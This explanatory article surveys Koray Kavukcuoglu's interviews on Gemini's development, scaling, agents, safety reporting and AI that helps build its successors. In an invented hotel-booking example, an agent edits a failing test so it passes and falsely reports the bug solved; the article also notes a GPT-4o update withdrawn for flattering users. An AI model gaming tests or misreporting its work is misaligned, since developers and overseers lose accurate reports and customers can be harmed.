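# Koray Kavukcuoglu's podcast and press interviews as Google's AI leader, 2024–2025

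## Who Kavukcuoglu is and which interviews he gave

Koray Kavukcuoglu is a Turkish computer scientist who has led Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, since August 2026. Before that he was its chief technology officer (CTO), and from June 2025 he was also Google's chief AI architect. Both posts closely involved him in work on Gemini, the family of general-purpose AI models that Google first released in December 2023. In 2025 he gave a few interviews about how Google builds these models and where he expects them to lead.

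Kavukcuoglu was an aerospace engineer before he turned to computer science, as Albergotti reported in the Semafor article *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* (2025). He earned a doctorate at New York University, where he worked under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. He joined DeepMind as a researcher in 2012, when it was an independent London company. Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million and later merged it with Google Brain, its other AI research group, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis.

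Kavukcuoglu founded DeepMind's team for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Google's short biography of him, *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, credits "his team" with the Deep Q-Network (DQN) and WaveNet, though both had many authors. DQN learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score, without anyone programming in a strategy. WaveNet produced speech by predicting a sound wave one sample at a time, with thousands of samples in each second of audio. Kavukcuoglu rose to vice president of research, and he was CTO by May 2024, when Google held I/O, its yearly developer conference.

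On 11 June 2025 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told staff in a memo that Kavukcuoglu would become chief AI architect, a new senior vice president post reporting directly to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu remained CTO of DeepMind, where Hassabis was chief executive, and moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Pichai wanted him to get new models into Google's products faster. According to Albergotti, Kavukcuoglu had already been doing some of this informally for months, briefing people around the company on where the models' abilities were heading so that product teams could plan ahead.

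The larger change came in August 2026, when Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of Google DeepMind and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took charge as senior vice president, responsible for Gemini model development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. He kept the architect's title, as the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News noted on 6 August in *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*.

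The promotion gives his earlier interviews more weight, mostly as evidence of his intentions. His stated priorities matter more now because he can act on them with fewer people above him, but his 2025 forecasts are no more likely to be right. He also had an important role before the promotion. In a farewell message to staff, Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". Such messages tend to be generous, but the remark fits the duties Kavukcuoglu already had in 2025.

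### Terms used in the interviews

Kavukcuoglu and his interviewers tend to use some technical terms without explaining them. Developers build a model like Gemini in two stages. During pre-training, a neural network learns to predict large amounts of data. During post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, more data and larger networks. Much of that computing power goes into training, but a model also needs some each time it works on an answer, called inference-time compute. Deep Think, a Gemini mode that Google announced in May 2025, uses extra inference-time compute on hard problems. Google runs much of this work on tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips it designs itself.

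In November 2025, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu introduced Gemini 3, that year's main new model, and Antigravity, Google's platform for developing software with agents, in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using a browser. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to run an outside program and return the result to the model.

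A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. Companies usually support the claim that a model is at the frontier with its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Speakers define it differently, so two people who disagree about how near it is may mean different things by the term. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to help build their own more capable successors.

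### The interviews

No long interview with Kavukcuoglu from 2024 has been found so far, although he was CTO all that year and may well have made brief remarks. His speaker page for I/O 2024, Google's *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, gives his title but lists no session. When Google launched Gemini 2.0 on 11 December 2024, other people spoke about it publicly. Hassabis talked to Axios (2024) about models that act as well as answer. Tulsee Doshi, who led product management for Gemini, demonstrated the model at a press conference, according to a VentureBeat report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unveils Gemini 2.0*. Google's *Listen to a deep dive conversation about Gemini 2.0* (2024) names Doshi as the guest on the company's own podcast about the release.

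This leaves a gap. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering, and the industry began to shift effort towards inference-time compute. It is unknown how Kavukcuoglu saw that shift as it happened. The nearest earlier text is a set of five questions and answers published by Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering ahead of the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, when he was still vice president of research and technology. The academy asked him almost entirely about risk and how to reduce it, and his main practical answer was better evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do and what harm might follow. He also mentioned in passing that building AI is exploratory work with no recipe, an idea he repeated in interviews two years later.

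The 2025 record opens on 20 May, as that year's I/O got under way, with a 30-minute episode of the Big Technology Podcast. Its host is Alex Kantrowitz, an independent technology journalist. The description of the episode, Big Technology's *Google DeepMind CTO* (2025), mentions five subjects:

- the value of sheer scale compared with new techniques;
- Deep Think and what extra inference-time compute might do for reasoning;
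- Veo 3, Google's video generator, which adds matching sound;
- whether companies should release their models openly or keep them proprietary;
- what a ten per cent improvement in model quality might make possible for users.

At the same conference, Kavukcuoglu sat on a panel with Liz Reid, the head of Search, and Josh Woodward, who was in charge of Google Labs and the Gemini app. Logan Kilpatrick, then a group product manager at Google, moderated. James Manyika (2025), a Google senior vice president, summarised the session in a few lines in *Highlights from the Dialogues stage at I/O 2025*, without giving its running time. The panel discussed the background to the week's announcements and talked about making the Gemini app more personal and proactive, so that it might offer help before a user asks. Manyika attributed these points to "the group", so it is impossible to tell without the recording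 which of them, if any, Kavukcuoglu made.

In November 2025, Kilpatrick interviewed him again, this time alone, for the launch of Gemini 3. The interview was on Release Notes, the Google podcast that had hosted Doshi eleven months earlier. The launch announcement opened with a note from Pichai, and Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis signed the part that followed.

The last interview of the period was with Melissa Heikkilä of the Financial Times. In *An interview with Google DeepMind CTO Koray Kavukcuoglu on his new role*, Heikkilä asked about the architect's job, Gemini 3 and progress towards AGI. The exact publication date is uncertain, but the interview appeared in December 2025 or the first days of January 2026, so it concerns the state of things at the end of 2025. OODA Loop's summary, *Google's Koray Kavukcuoglu*, was online by 10 January 2026 and mentions the "code red" that Sam Altman, the head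 of OpenAI, declared at the start of December over the need to improve ChatGPT.

Several conversations from 2026 let readers check which of his earlier positions he kept and which he changed. At I/O 2026 Kilpatrick hosted him again, this time with Jeff Dean, Noam Shazeer and Oriol Vinyals, three other senior figures behind Gemini. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* is an edited transcript of that talk. After his promotion, Google published an interview with him about Gemini's change from chatbot to agent. Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* reported on it on 2 September. Jessica Lessin, founder of the technology publication The Information, interviewed him on stage in San Francisco about Google's AI strategy and when autonomous systems will arrive. The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview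 Since Taking Over Google DeepMind* presents that conversation as his first interview in the new post, but it is unclear whether it came before the one Google published.

### In-house and independent interviewers

A Google employee asked the questions in two of the four 2025 conversations. Kilpatrick leads Google AI Studio and the Gemini API, according to Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*. Outside developers use these tools to try Gemini models and build them into their own software. Kilpatrick's products therefore depend on the models Kavukcuoglu's teams deliver, and both men had an interest in Gemini 3 being well received. Everyone on stage at the I/O panel worked for Google.

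Answers given to a colleague can still be true, and a colleague who knows the work can ask how a team fixed a particular weakness, which an outsider might not know to ask. But a colleague tends not to challenge the answers. If Kavukcuoglu tells Kilpatrick that progress is not slowing, Kilpatrick has little reason to ask what evidence would change his mind, or to bring up a rival's better result. A favourable claim from an in-house interview therefore needs outside support. An admission needs less, because nobody pressed him for it and it worked slightly against the purpose of the interview.

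Kantrowitz came to the same conference with a more sceptical agenda. In *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*, published the day after the podcast, Kantrowitz (2025) set Google's announcements against the industry's doubts about how much the models could improve and whether any path led to AGI. He followed the same line of questioning when he presented scale and new techniques to Kavukcuoglu as alternatives. But the podcast covered five subjects in half an hour, which left about six minutes for each and little time for follow-up. Kantrowitz's independence also had limits. Google had him interview Hassabis and the company's co-founder Sergey Brin on its own conference stage that week, and a journalist who relies on such access may hesitate to put it at risk.

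Heikkilä was probably best placed to press him, because she works for a newspaper with no stake in Gemini and spoke to him after competitors had had time to respond to the new model. But her interview circulates largely through other people's summaries. OODA Loop states that Google benefits from owning every layer of its AI business, from chips to products, but does not attribute the point to anyone, so it could be his argument or Heikkilä's background. Telecom Live's *Google DeepMind CTO Koray Kavukcuoglu on AI capabilities* reproduces one sentence of his about the missing recipe for AGI, with an ellipsis in the middle and an explanation in square brackets, so part of its wording comes from an editor. These summaries are good enough to establish what he talked about, but much weaker evidence of his exact words or how firmly he spoke.

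All four 2025 interviews also took place close to product launches. Two fell in the week Google announced Deep Think and Veo 3, and the other two followed Gemini 3. Launches shape much of what gets discussed, and they give an executive good reason to focus on what the new model does better than the last one. They also make his claims easier to check, because the product is on sale and outsiders can test it. None of the four interviews dates from the summer of 2025, just after Pichai made him chief AI architect, and he had held the job for about half a year by the time Heikkilä asked about it. The academy's 2023 questions were not tied to a launch, and that conversation was mostly about safety.

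## Scaling, reasoning and the missing recipe for AGI

In the Release Notes interview of November 2025, Kilpatrick asked Kavukcuoglu how Google DeepMind balances open-ended research against making Gemini bigger. His reply is his fullest explanation that year of what he thinks drives AI forward. Wallstreetcn's *How can Gemini turn the tide?* (2025) contains a long, machine-translated text of the conversation, which conveys his argument well but is unreliable for his exact wording.

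### The argument against relying on scale

Kavukcuoglu accepts that scale matters. He told Kilpatrick that AI had taken off partly because computer hardware and the data on the internet had reached the right point. He also said that the team built Nano Banana Pro, the image generator Google released that month, by taking the architecture of Gemini 3 Pro, applying what it had learned from the previous version and scaling it up.

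But he sees bigger training runs as only one source of progress. He said there were new ideas in data, pre-training and post-training, and that people on the Gemini project were trying new architectures. He was sure that in twenty years the field would have moved on from the architecture of today's large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks behind chatbots.

Kavukcuoglu also thinks that nobody knows which combination of these things will produce AGI. "We do not have… the recipe of how to build AGI," he told Heikkilä. "We" could mean Google or the whole field, and Telecom Live, which reprinted the sentence, takes it both ways. He had already made the point to Kilpatrick. About 38 minutes into that interview, he said the biggest risk to Gemini was running out of innovation, because he did not believe Google had found a final formula that it only had to carry out.

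Kavukcuoglu's conclusion also requires him to believe that today's methods will stop short of AGI, because someone who bets on pure scaling can agree that nobody has a proven recipe and still expect those methods to get there with enough computing power. In Wallstreetcn's text, he calls it a dangerous illusion that scaling alone could bring breakthroughs, but the passage is far more polished than the talk around it, and the phrase may be the translator's. The reason he gave was mostly historical. When LLMs first showed what they could do, he realised that DeepMind, though a leading laboratory, had invested too little in some areas. He concluded that it should explore widely and avoid fixing on one architecture.

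The same history also supports a different lesson, that Google's trouble came from dividing its resources among too many teams. At I/O 2026, Jeff Dean recalled that before Gemini, Google was splitting its ideas and computing power among several teams, and that he had written a half-page memo calling this silly. According to The Transcript Desk, Kavukcuoglu agreed that AI research had once been mainly about exploration and had come to need "a focused operation".

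He tries to follow both lessons by concentrating people and computing power on one main model while other groups in Google DeepMind and Google Research explore ideas that the Gemini project is too constrained to try. He told Kilpatrick that Gemini is a goal and that its architecture hardly matters, so Google could replace the whole design and keep the name. That flexibility allows for better ideas, but it also makes it hard to say what would count as Gemini failing.

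Google published the interview under the title "This Is How We Are Going to Build AGI", which sounds like a claim to have the recipe but is compatible with the "no recipe" statement. The phrase seems to come from an earlier passage about his job as chief architect, where he said that Google would have to reach AGI through its products and close contact with the people who use them. This describes how Google expects to find out what its models lack, but not which algorithm will provide what is missing or how much computing power that will take.

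In the translated text, he calls this the only way to AGI, which is in some tension with his statement that the solution is unknown. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go from scratch in under 24 hours by playing against itself, without users. Hassabis mentioned this example to Kantrowitz in May 2025, but cautioned that the real world is far messier than games, which are narrow and well described.

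### Deep Think and inference-time compute

Deep Think is Kavukcuoglu's best example of a new method that worked. An ordinary language model starts answering at once, while a reasoning model first works through the problem in writing, where it can try an approach, correct mistakes and start again. Longer reasoning uses more inference-time compute. Deep Think also runs several lines of reasoning in parallel and checks them against each other, as Kantrowitz described it to Hassabis on stage.

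Kavukcuoglu discussed the mode on the Big Technology Podcast, and Hassabis explained its appeal that same week. "The more time you give it, the better it will be," Hassabis told Kantrowitz, citing DeepMind's game-playing systems as evidence. With search switched off, such a system played its first-choice move and was roughly as strong as a human master. Switching search on added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, which measures chess players' strength. A player with a 600-point advantage can expect to take about 97% of the points in a match.

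Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer can improve accuracy. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and its tries are independent. With five tries, the chance of exactly three right answers is 34.6%, of four 25.9% and of five 7.8%, so the majority is right about 68% of the time. With 25 tries, this rises to about 85%.

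This example shows only the principle, not Google's method. It also depends on generous assumptions. Tries by the same model tend to share blind spots, so they are not independent. If the model were right only 40% of the time, taking the majority of five tries would lower its accuracy to about 32%. Voting is also useless for mathematical proofs, since two correct proofs may look nothing alike. For proofs, the model needs to recognise when it has produced a good answer. A model that could do this perfectly would need only one success in five tries, and at 60% a try it would get one about 99% of the time. Much of the value of parallel reasoning therefore depends on how well the model checks its own work.

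Google tested the method in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. An advanced version of Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. It worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. A year earlier, Google's specialised systems had reached silver-medal standard, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took days.

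Kavukcuoglu told Kilpatrick that teams can be tempted to build something just for a contest like this. His teams try to use the contest to improve what they already have, or to find ideas that will fit into the existing models, because he believes the technology is general. Deep Think is a side branch. It can spend hours on one problem, which would be far too slow and expensive for most people's questions, and whatever works can go back into the main model. In May, Hassabis also spoke of bringing promising ideas into Gemini's "main branch".

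The IMO entry fits this description fairly well, though Google tailored it somewhat by giving the model a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on how to approach IMO questions. Kavukcuoglu also said that everyone could use the model from the contest, which was only loosely true at first. The Deep Think that Google released to subscribers in August 2025 was a faster variant that reached bronze-medal standard in the company's own tests, while the gold-medal version went to a small group of mathematicians and other academics. OpenAI announced the same score of 35 in July 2025 for its own experimental reasoning model, so the gains from inference-time compute were evidently not unique to Google.

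Even so, when Kantrowitz asked whether Deep Think was one of the few advances still needed for AGI, Hassabis said only that it was "maybe part of one". He said that a system that can solve a conjecture still falls short of one that can propose a conjecture worth solving.

### One model for text, images and video

Kilpatrick also asked whether Google's goal was a single model. A colleague had promised in December 2024 that Google would unify its Gemini models, yet a year later it still had separate ones for images and video. Kavukcuoglu treated a single model as a hypothesis to test and warned against being ideological about it. He said the architectures were becoming more alike and that he expected something closer to one model in the near future, but that getting there would take a lot of innovation.

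According to Wallstreetcn, Kavukcuoglu explained that a model's learning signals come from its output, and that for Gemini these were mainly text and code. Code is useful because a program either runs or fails, and a developer can use the result in training. Images were harder because they offer no such simple test. Kavukcuoglu said people expect every pixel to be right, and the pixels must also form a coherent picture. For example, a hand with flawless skin is still wrong if it has six fingers.

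Hassabis had said something similar about the whole Gemini project in May, in a conversation with Kantrowitz and Brin. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that building Gemini to handle several kinds of data from the beginning made the early work harder than it would have been for a text-only model, but he thought Google was now seeing the benefits.

Google presented Gemini Omni at I/O in May 2026, about six months after Kavukcuoglu's forecast. Sequoia Capital, introducing an interview with Kilpatrick, described it as a single model built to replace several systems. Kavukcuoglu said in the I/O conversation that the original Gemini mostly understood things and answered in text, while Veo turned text into video. Google made Omni by training these abilities together. He wanted a model that could simulate the physical world, partly because a simulation lets researchers check what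 the model has understood.

Omni shows that joint training was possible, as Kavukcuoglu had forecast, but it is weaker evidence that one model can do everything best. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash that same week with an emphasis on coding, so it still offered more than one model. Kavukcuoglu also expressed a "hope" that better understanding of text would improve the model's grasp of the physical world. He thought Google saw this happening with each new version, but he gave no measurements.

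The explanation for Omni's success also complicates Kavukcuoglu's argument about innovation. In November 2025 he had said that the problem was finding the right new ideas. But Oriol Vinyals, who leads Gemini with Dean and Shazeer, said in The Transcript Desk's four-way conversation that consistency in video now emerged from training at scale on a wider mix of data. In older systems, an object would often vanish when it turned, and researchers had to plan for such things by hand. Vinyals added that the change was not easy and that the team had needed to get its recipes right, so both explanations may hold. Still, scale contributed a good deal to solving the problem Kavukcuoglu had used to show the need for new ideas.

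### Benchmarks and the pace of progress

In Wallstreetcn's text of the Release Notes interview, Kilpatrick, rather than Kavukcuoglu, opened by claiming that progress had not slowed. Kavukcuoglu replied that he was excited by the research, and argued that people who see a bottleneck may be looking at only one or two benchmarks. Researchers design a benchmark around a task that models do poorly, so it saturates as the models improve. Someone then has to write a harder test, and he thought only people close to the frontier could know what should be in it.

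His example was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Scores had already risen most of the way from the 20s to the 90s, so each new model could add only a little. He accepted that the remaining questions were hard and still a meaningful test.

This is a good explanation for a score that stalls near 100%, but not for one that stalls at 50%. Anyone who uses it should also be able to point to newer tests on which models are still improving fast. Kilpatrick gave an example in the interview, saying that models had started near zero on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and that Deep Think could now solve more than 40% of it.

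Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many disciplines, is another such test. Kavukcuoglu told Kilpatrick that his teams test candidate models on it before a release. In the Gemini 3 announcement, he and Hassabis reported that Deep Think scored 41.0% without tools. The best model had scored 8% about ten months earlier, when Phan and colleagues introduced the benchmark in January 2025. The increase suggests that progress had not stalled, though two scores are too few to show whether its pace changed.

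The benchmark's origin also fits Kavukcuoglu's account. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it because the best models were already scoring above 90% on popular older tests.

Rising benchmark scores do not show how much the models have improved at other tasks. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised this problem in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025, a week after Gemini 3 came out. He was puzzled that models could do so well on tests and still disappoint in practice, and he suspected that their training was too narrow. Kavukcuoglu partly agrees. He told Kilpatrick that benchmarks never match technical progress completely, and he gives more weight to what people do with the models.

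### Hassabis and Sutskever

Hassabis was Kavukcuoglu's superior in 2025, and the two men differ mainly in emphasis. When Kantrowitz asked whether scale was still the star, Hassabis said a laboratory should push known techniques to the maximum and also work on the innovation it will need in six months or a year. Brin, who was on stage with him, guessed that better algorithms would matter even more than extra computing power. According to Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*, Hassabis said effort was split about evenly between scaling and innovation, and bet that AGI will need both.

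He is more specific than Kavukcuoglu about what is missing. In May 2025 he thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs and was five to ten years away. He later told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that nobody had yet worked out how to make a model learn continuously. He also wanted better memory and more efficient use of the text a model can consider at once. People can check this list as research advances, while Kavukcuoglu's statement that there is no recipe is harder to fault but less informative.

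Sutskever went further than either of them. He divided the recent history of AI into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and a new age of research from 2026, give or take a few years. He told Patel that making models a hundred times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but something important would still be missing, though he would not say what he thought it was.

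Sutskever had a commercial interest in this view. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion to pursue research, and it would struggle against much larger rivals if computing power decided everything. Google would benefit in that case, because it has enormous data centres and designs its own chips. Kavukcuoglu's doubts about scale are therefore more telling, although a research leader also has reason to stress the value of research.

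Researchers also improve their methods through many small changes to data and training, and a long series of these might lead to AGI without a fundamentally new idea.

Kavukcuoglu has since credited some of Google's recent gains to AI that helps build its successors, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Running such systems takes computing power, so the risk of running out of innovation, which has worried him, may increasingly depend on the supply of chips.

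## Agents, products and safety

In the Release Notes interview of November 2025, Kavukcuoglu described agents mainly through their tools. A model can call existing tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, and use the results in its reasoning. It can also write its own tools. He considered code especially important because so much of life now happens on computers, and a model that writes good code can act on almost anything digital.

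A chatbot can explain how to check 400 receipts for any that were claimed twice, but an agent with access to the files can do the check itself. It can write and run a short program that compares dates, sellers and amounts, then give the user a list. The user doesn't need to see the code. According to OODA Loop, Gemini 3 could already do something similar in Google Search, building interactive apps and widgets in response to queries.

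The tools also limit what an agent can do. At I/O 2026, Noam Shazeer predicted that agents would show how slow existing software is, because people designed it to work at human speed. He said that in a task that takes 30 days, 29 and a half are spent waiting. That figure is probably not a measurement, but his point fairly qualifies Kavukcuoglu's claim.

Kavukcuoglu admitted to Kilpatrick that Gemini was weaker at agentic work than at images and video. He explained that research moves faster when researchers test a model in conditions that resemble real use. This makes sense for images, since a researcher can ask for a picture and look at it much as a customer would. A short programming exercise is a poor copy of a real software project, which may have thousands of files, outdated parts and an owner who is vague about what they want. But Google may also have put fewer people on agents or started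 later, and Kavukcuoglu's explanation also supported releasing a product, which Google was about to do anyway.

That product was Antigravity, which Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu launched alongside Gemini 3. It lets agents work in a developer's code editor, command line and browser, so Google's researchers could see how well the model worked on real projects. By 2026, according to Sequoia Capital's introduction to its interview with Kilpatrick, Antigravity had grown into the common agent system behind Search, the Gemini app, Google Cloud and AI Studio. Such a system, often called a harness, is software that gives a model tools and instructions. Kilpatrick expects much of this software to last only about 12 months before models can do its work themselves. If he is right, Google may benefit longest from what its researchers learn from Antigravity's users.

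### Building AGI with users

Kavukcuoglu told Kilpatrick that his job as chief architect was to make sure that Google's products had its best technology. Google was pursuing AGI through those products, and he spoke of building it together with their users. "Together" overstates the users' role, since they mostly contribute by running into a model's faults and do not choose the research goals or decide when a model is ready.

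Kavukcuoglu argues that when Google releases a model and people use it for real work, researchers see where it fails. They turn those failures into a training signal, a measure of success that training can improve, so the next model is better at the work people wanted done.

An invented example shows what each step requires. A developer runs a hotel-booking site that counts nights by dividing the hours of a stay by 24 and rounding down. When the clocks go forward in spring, a two-night stay lasts 47 hours, so the site charges for one night. The developer asks an agent in Antigravity to fix this. The agent changes the code, but one of the project's automatic tests still fails. The agent then edits the test to make it pass and reports that the problem is solved. The developer notices and rejects the change.

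Google learns from the rejection only that something went wrong. The model may have misunderstood how clocks change, or it may have understood and taken a shortcut. Researchers have to work out which, then build similar tasks with hidden tests that the agent can't edit. The model attempts these tasks many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. If researchers measured success only by the visible tests, they would be training the model to cheat. They also need to try the model on different problems, since it might have learned only about hotel bookings.

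The loop therefore works only if researchers interpret failures well, which a large number of users doesn't guarantee. In the I/O 2026 conversation, Oriol Vinyals said evaluation was one of the hardest parts of the work, particularly finding measures that users agree with. Jeff Dean was more confident, comparing Gemini with Google Search, where the company had long used people's behaviour to find shortcomings.

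Kavukcuoglu agreed with Dean. "You don't want to build intelligence in a black box," he said, according to The Transcript Desk, and he argued that researchers need people to use a model before they can know what it requires. But earlier in the same conversation, he said he cared most about what he would use for his own work the next day and whether his colleagues would complain about it. Google can get that sort of feedback without a public release, though its staff are unusually good at programming and would probably miss problems that trouble a teacher or an accountant.

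### Objections to learning from products

Feedback from product users can push research towards whatever pleases them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively. The company traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the hotel example, a less careful developer might have accepted the agent's change, and Google would then have recorded a failure as a success.

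It can also push research towards what sells. Software companies pay well for coding agents, and their failures are easy to notice. An idea for a different kind of neural network may earn nothing for years. Kavukcuoglu's answer in November 2025 was to leave such ideas to groups outside the Gemini project.

A year later that protection looked somewhat weaker. Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, reported that the laboratory wanted one general approach for both science and products, and was moving away from separate teams for projects such as nuclear fusion and AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. Kavukcuoglu has not necessarily gone back on his answer, because teams working on fusion are different from teams inventing new architectures, but the change leaves less research separate from Gemini and its customers.

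He has also come to define progress through products. In a Google DeepMind podcast of November 2026, he said that there would never be a benchmark for AGI, and that the sign of AGI would be whether people left decisions to AI products, as Schock summarised it. This avoids the problem of saturated tests, but trust is an imperfect measure of ability. People may trust a product out of habit or because its answers sound confident, and they may distrust a reliable one.

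The other main objection is that learning from released products exposes the public to their faults. The developer in the example spotted the edited test, but another might have put the change online and undercharged hundreds of guests. Such mistakes are more serious with agents because they act directly on files and accounts, while a chatbot's bad advice causes no harm until someone follows it. Kavukcuoglu's closest reply is his view that safety has to be part of a model before anyone uses it.

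### What he said about safety

Kavukcuoglu told Kilpatrick that safety should be part of the data, pre-training and post-training from the start, as it is in engineering. Engineers, for example, calculate a bridge's loads before building it. For a model, this could mean removing dangerous material from the training data, testing the model during development, and teaching it during post-training to refuse harmful requests.

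Google does at least some of this. Its model card for the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro lists safety filtering among the steps used to prepare the training data. A model card is a short document that describes a model, its intended uses and its limitations. The entry supports his claim about data but doesn't show how much harmful material the filter caught or how this affected the finished model.

Kavukcuoglu's other views weaken the comparison with engineering. Bridge designers can rely on a mature theory of materials and long experience of how bridges fail, but he believes that nobody has the recipe for AGI and that the architecture of today's models will be replaced. Safety work can still begin early, but nobody can calculate in advance what the systems will have to withstand. His argument for products also depends on discovering faults through use, so he can't expect safety work before release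 to find all of them.

Safety took up little of his public conversation. Big Technology's description of the May 2025 podcast lists five subjects, and safety isn't one of them, though a short description may leave things out. The transcript of the I/O 2026 conversation is better evidence. Four of the people leading Gemini talked for about 40 minutes and predicted that models would help to improve themselves, but they didn't discuss loss of control, regulation or the conditions under which Google should stop. It was a friendly launch-week conversation, and Kilpatrick didn't ask about these subjects.

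### Google's record in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an experimental model, without a model card. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break promises the company had made to governments. After a G7 meeting in Hiroshima in October 2023, Google had agreed to a voluntary code that included public reporting on the abilities and limitations of advanced systems. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it made similar promises and also agreed to be open about its risk assessments. Google published the model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

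That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter making the same complaint, published by the campaign group PauseAI UK, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models were rigorously checked for safety, including by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. This was only a partial answer, because the letter also concerned how soon the public could read about the tests.

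The experimental label does not settle whether the delay was justified, because people could already use the model, and Kavukcuoglu himself argues that a company starts learning about a model's faults when people use it. He was CTO at the time, so the delay is relevant to how his laboratory applied the principle he later described to Kilpatrick. There is no public evidence that he personally decided to delay the model card.

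Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro. It published a safety report in November 2025, the month of the model's release. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies a set of rules that the company first issued in May 2024 and had revised twice by then. The rules cover severe risks in four areas:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
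- harmful manipulation of people;
- machine-learning research and development.

They also include what Google calls an exploratory approach to misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend.

These documents fill part of the gap left by the interviews. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a later version of the same rules, sets thresholds of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Kavukcuoglu seldom talks about these thresholds. A prompt report is good evidence that the company has become more open, but it is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because Google both writes the rules and judges whether its models have crossed the thresholds.

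The entry for machine-learning research is the most relevant to Kavukcuoglu's 2026 remarks, in which he credited models' ability to speed up AI development with Google's progress. A year earlier, the company was already treating that ability as a possible source of severe risk.

### AI that helps build Gemini

At I/O in May 2026, Kilpatrick asked his four guests what they expected to see in a year. Kavukcuoglu chose self-learning. He said researchers would gradually rely more on models that write code and would begin, at least in experiments, to use them to improve parts of Gemini. In The Transcript Desk's version, Dean made the bolder forecast that models and agents would generate "significant components of our models", with researchers guiding them, and Kavukcuoglu replied that it was hard to disagree. The transcript assigns one joke to different speakers in two places, so its speaker labels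 are not entirely reliable.

Kavukcuoglu's more cautious forecast seems to have come true within six months. On the Google DeepMind podcast of 19 November, he said that agents controlled part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that the agents choose experiments, manage budgets and carry out the work. Google has not disclosed how much of the computing power they control, so this could be anything from an interesting trial, if the share is 1%, to agents running much of the laboratory, if it is half.

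He went further in a Financial Times interview published on 29 November, crediting recursive self-improvement with Gemini's recent gains and with a faster schedule, which had produced four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, noted that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" was the newspaper's and did not appear in a direct quotation from Kavukcuoglu. The interview gave no figure for how much the method had helped.

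Ten days earlier, he had said on the podcast that Google was still far from full recursive self-improvement, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). The two statements are compatible if the later one concerns AI that helps researchers and the podcast remark concerns a system that could produce successive generations without them. Headlines tend to omit this distinction, which greatly affects both the potential benefits and the danger.

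Google's figures on code show how far the first kind has gone. The News International, drawing on the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, wrote that AI produced more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September. About 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Dean's forecast therefore looks plausible for software, but these figures don't measure whether AI can come up with the ideas behind a better model.

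In an earlier case, a large gain in one part of the work had a small effect on the whole. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent, made an important piece of Gemini's software 23% faster, which shortened training by about 1%, according to Faisal. Software that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so this piece must have accounted for roughly 5% of training time. Even making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that. Agents need to improve many such pieces, or find better training methods, to produce large overall gains.

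Google also has a financial reason to emphasise the method. In *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*, Efrati reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called it a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending in August 2026. Alphabet planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure that year. Kavukcuoglu's account may well be accurate, but it would also reassure nervous investors. Google has published too little for outsiders to separate the agents' contribution from that of extra chips and human ideas.

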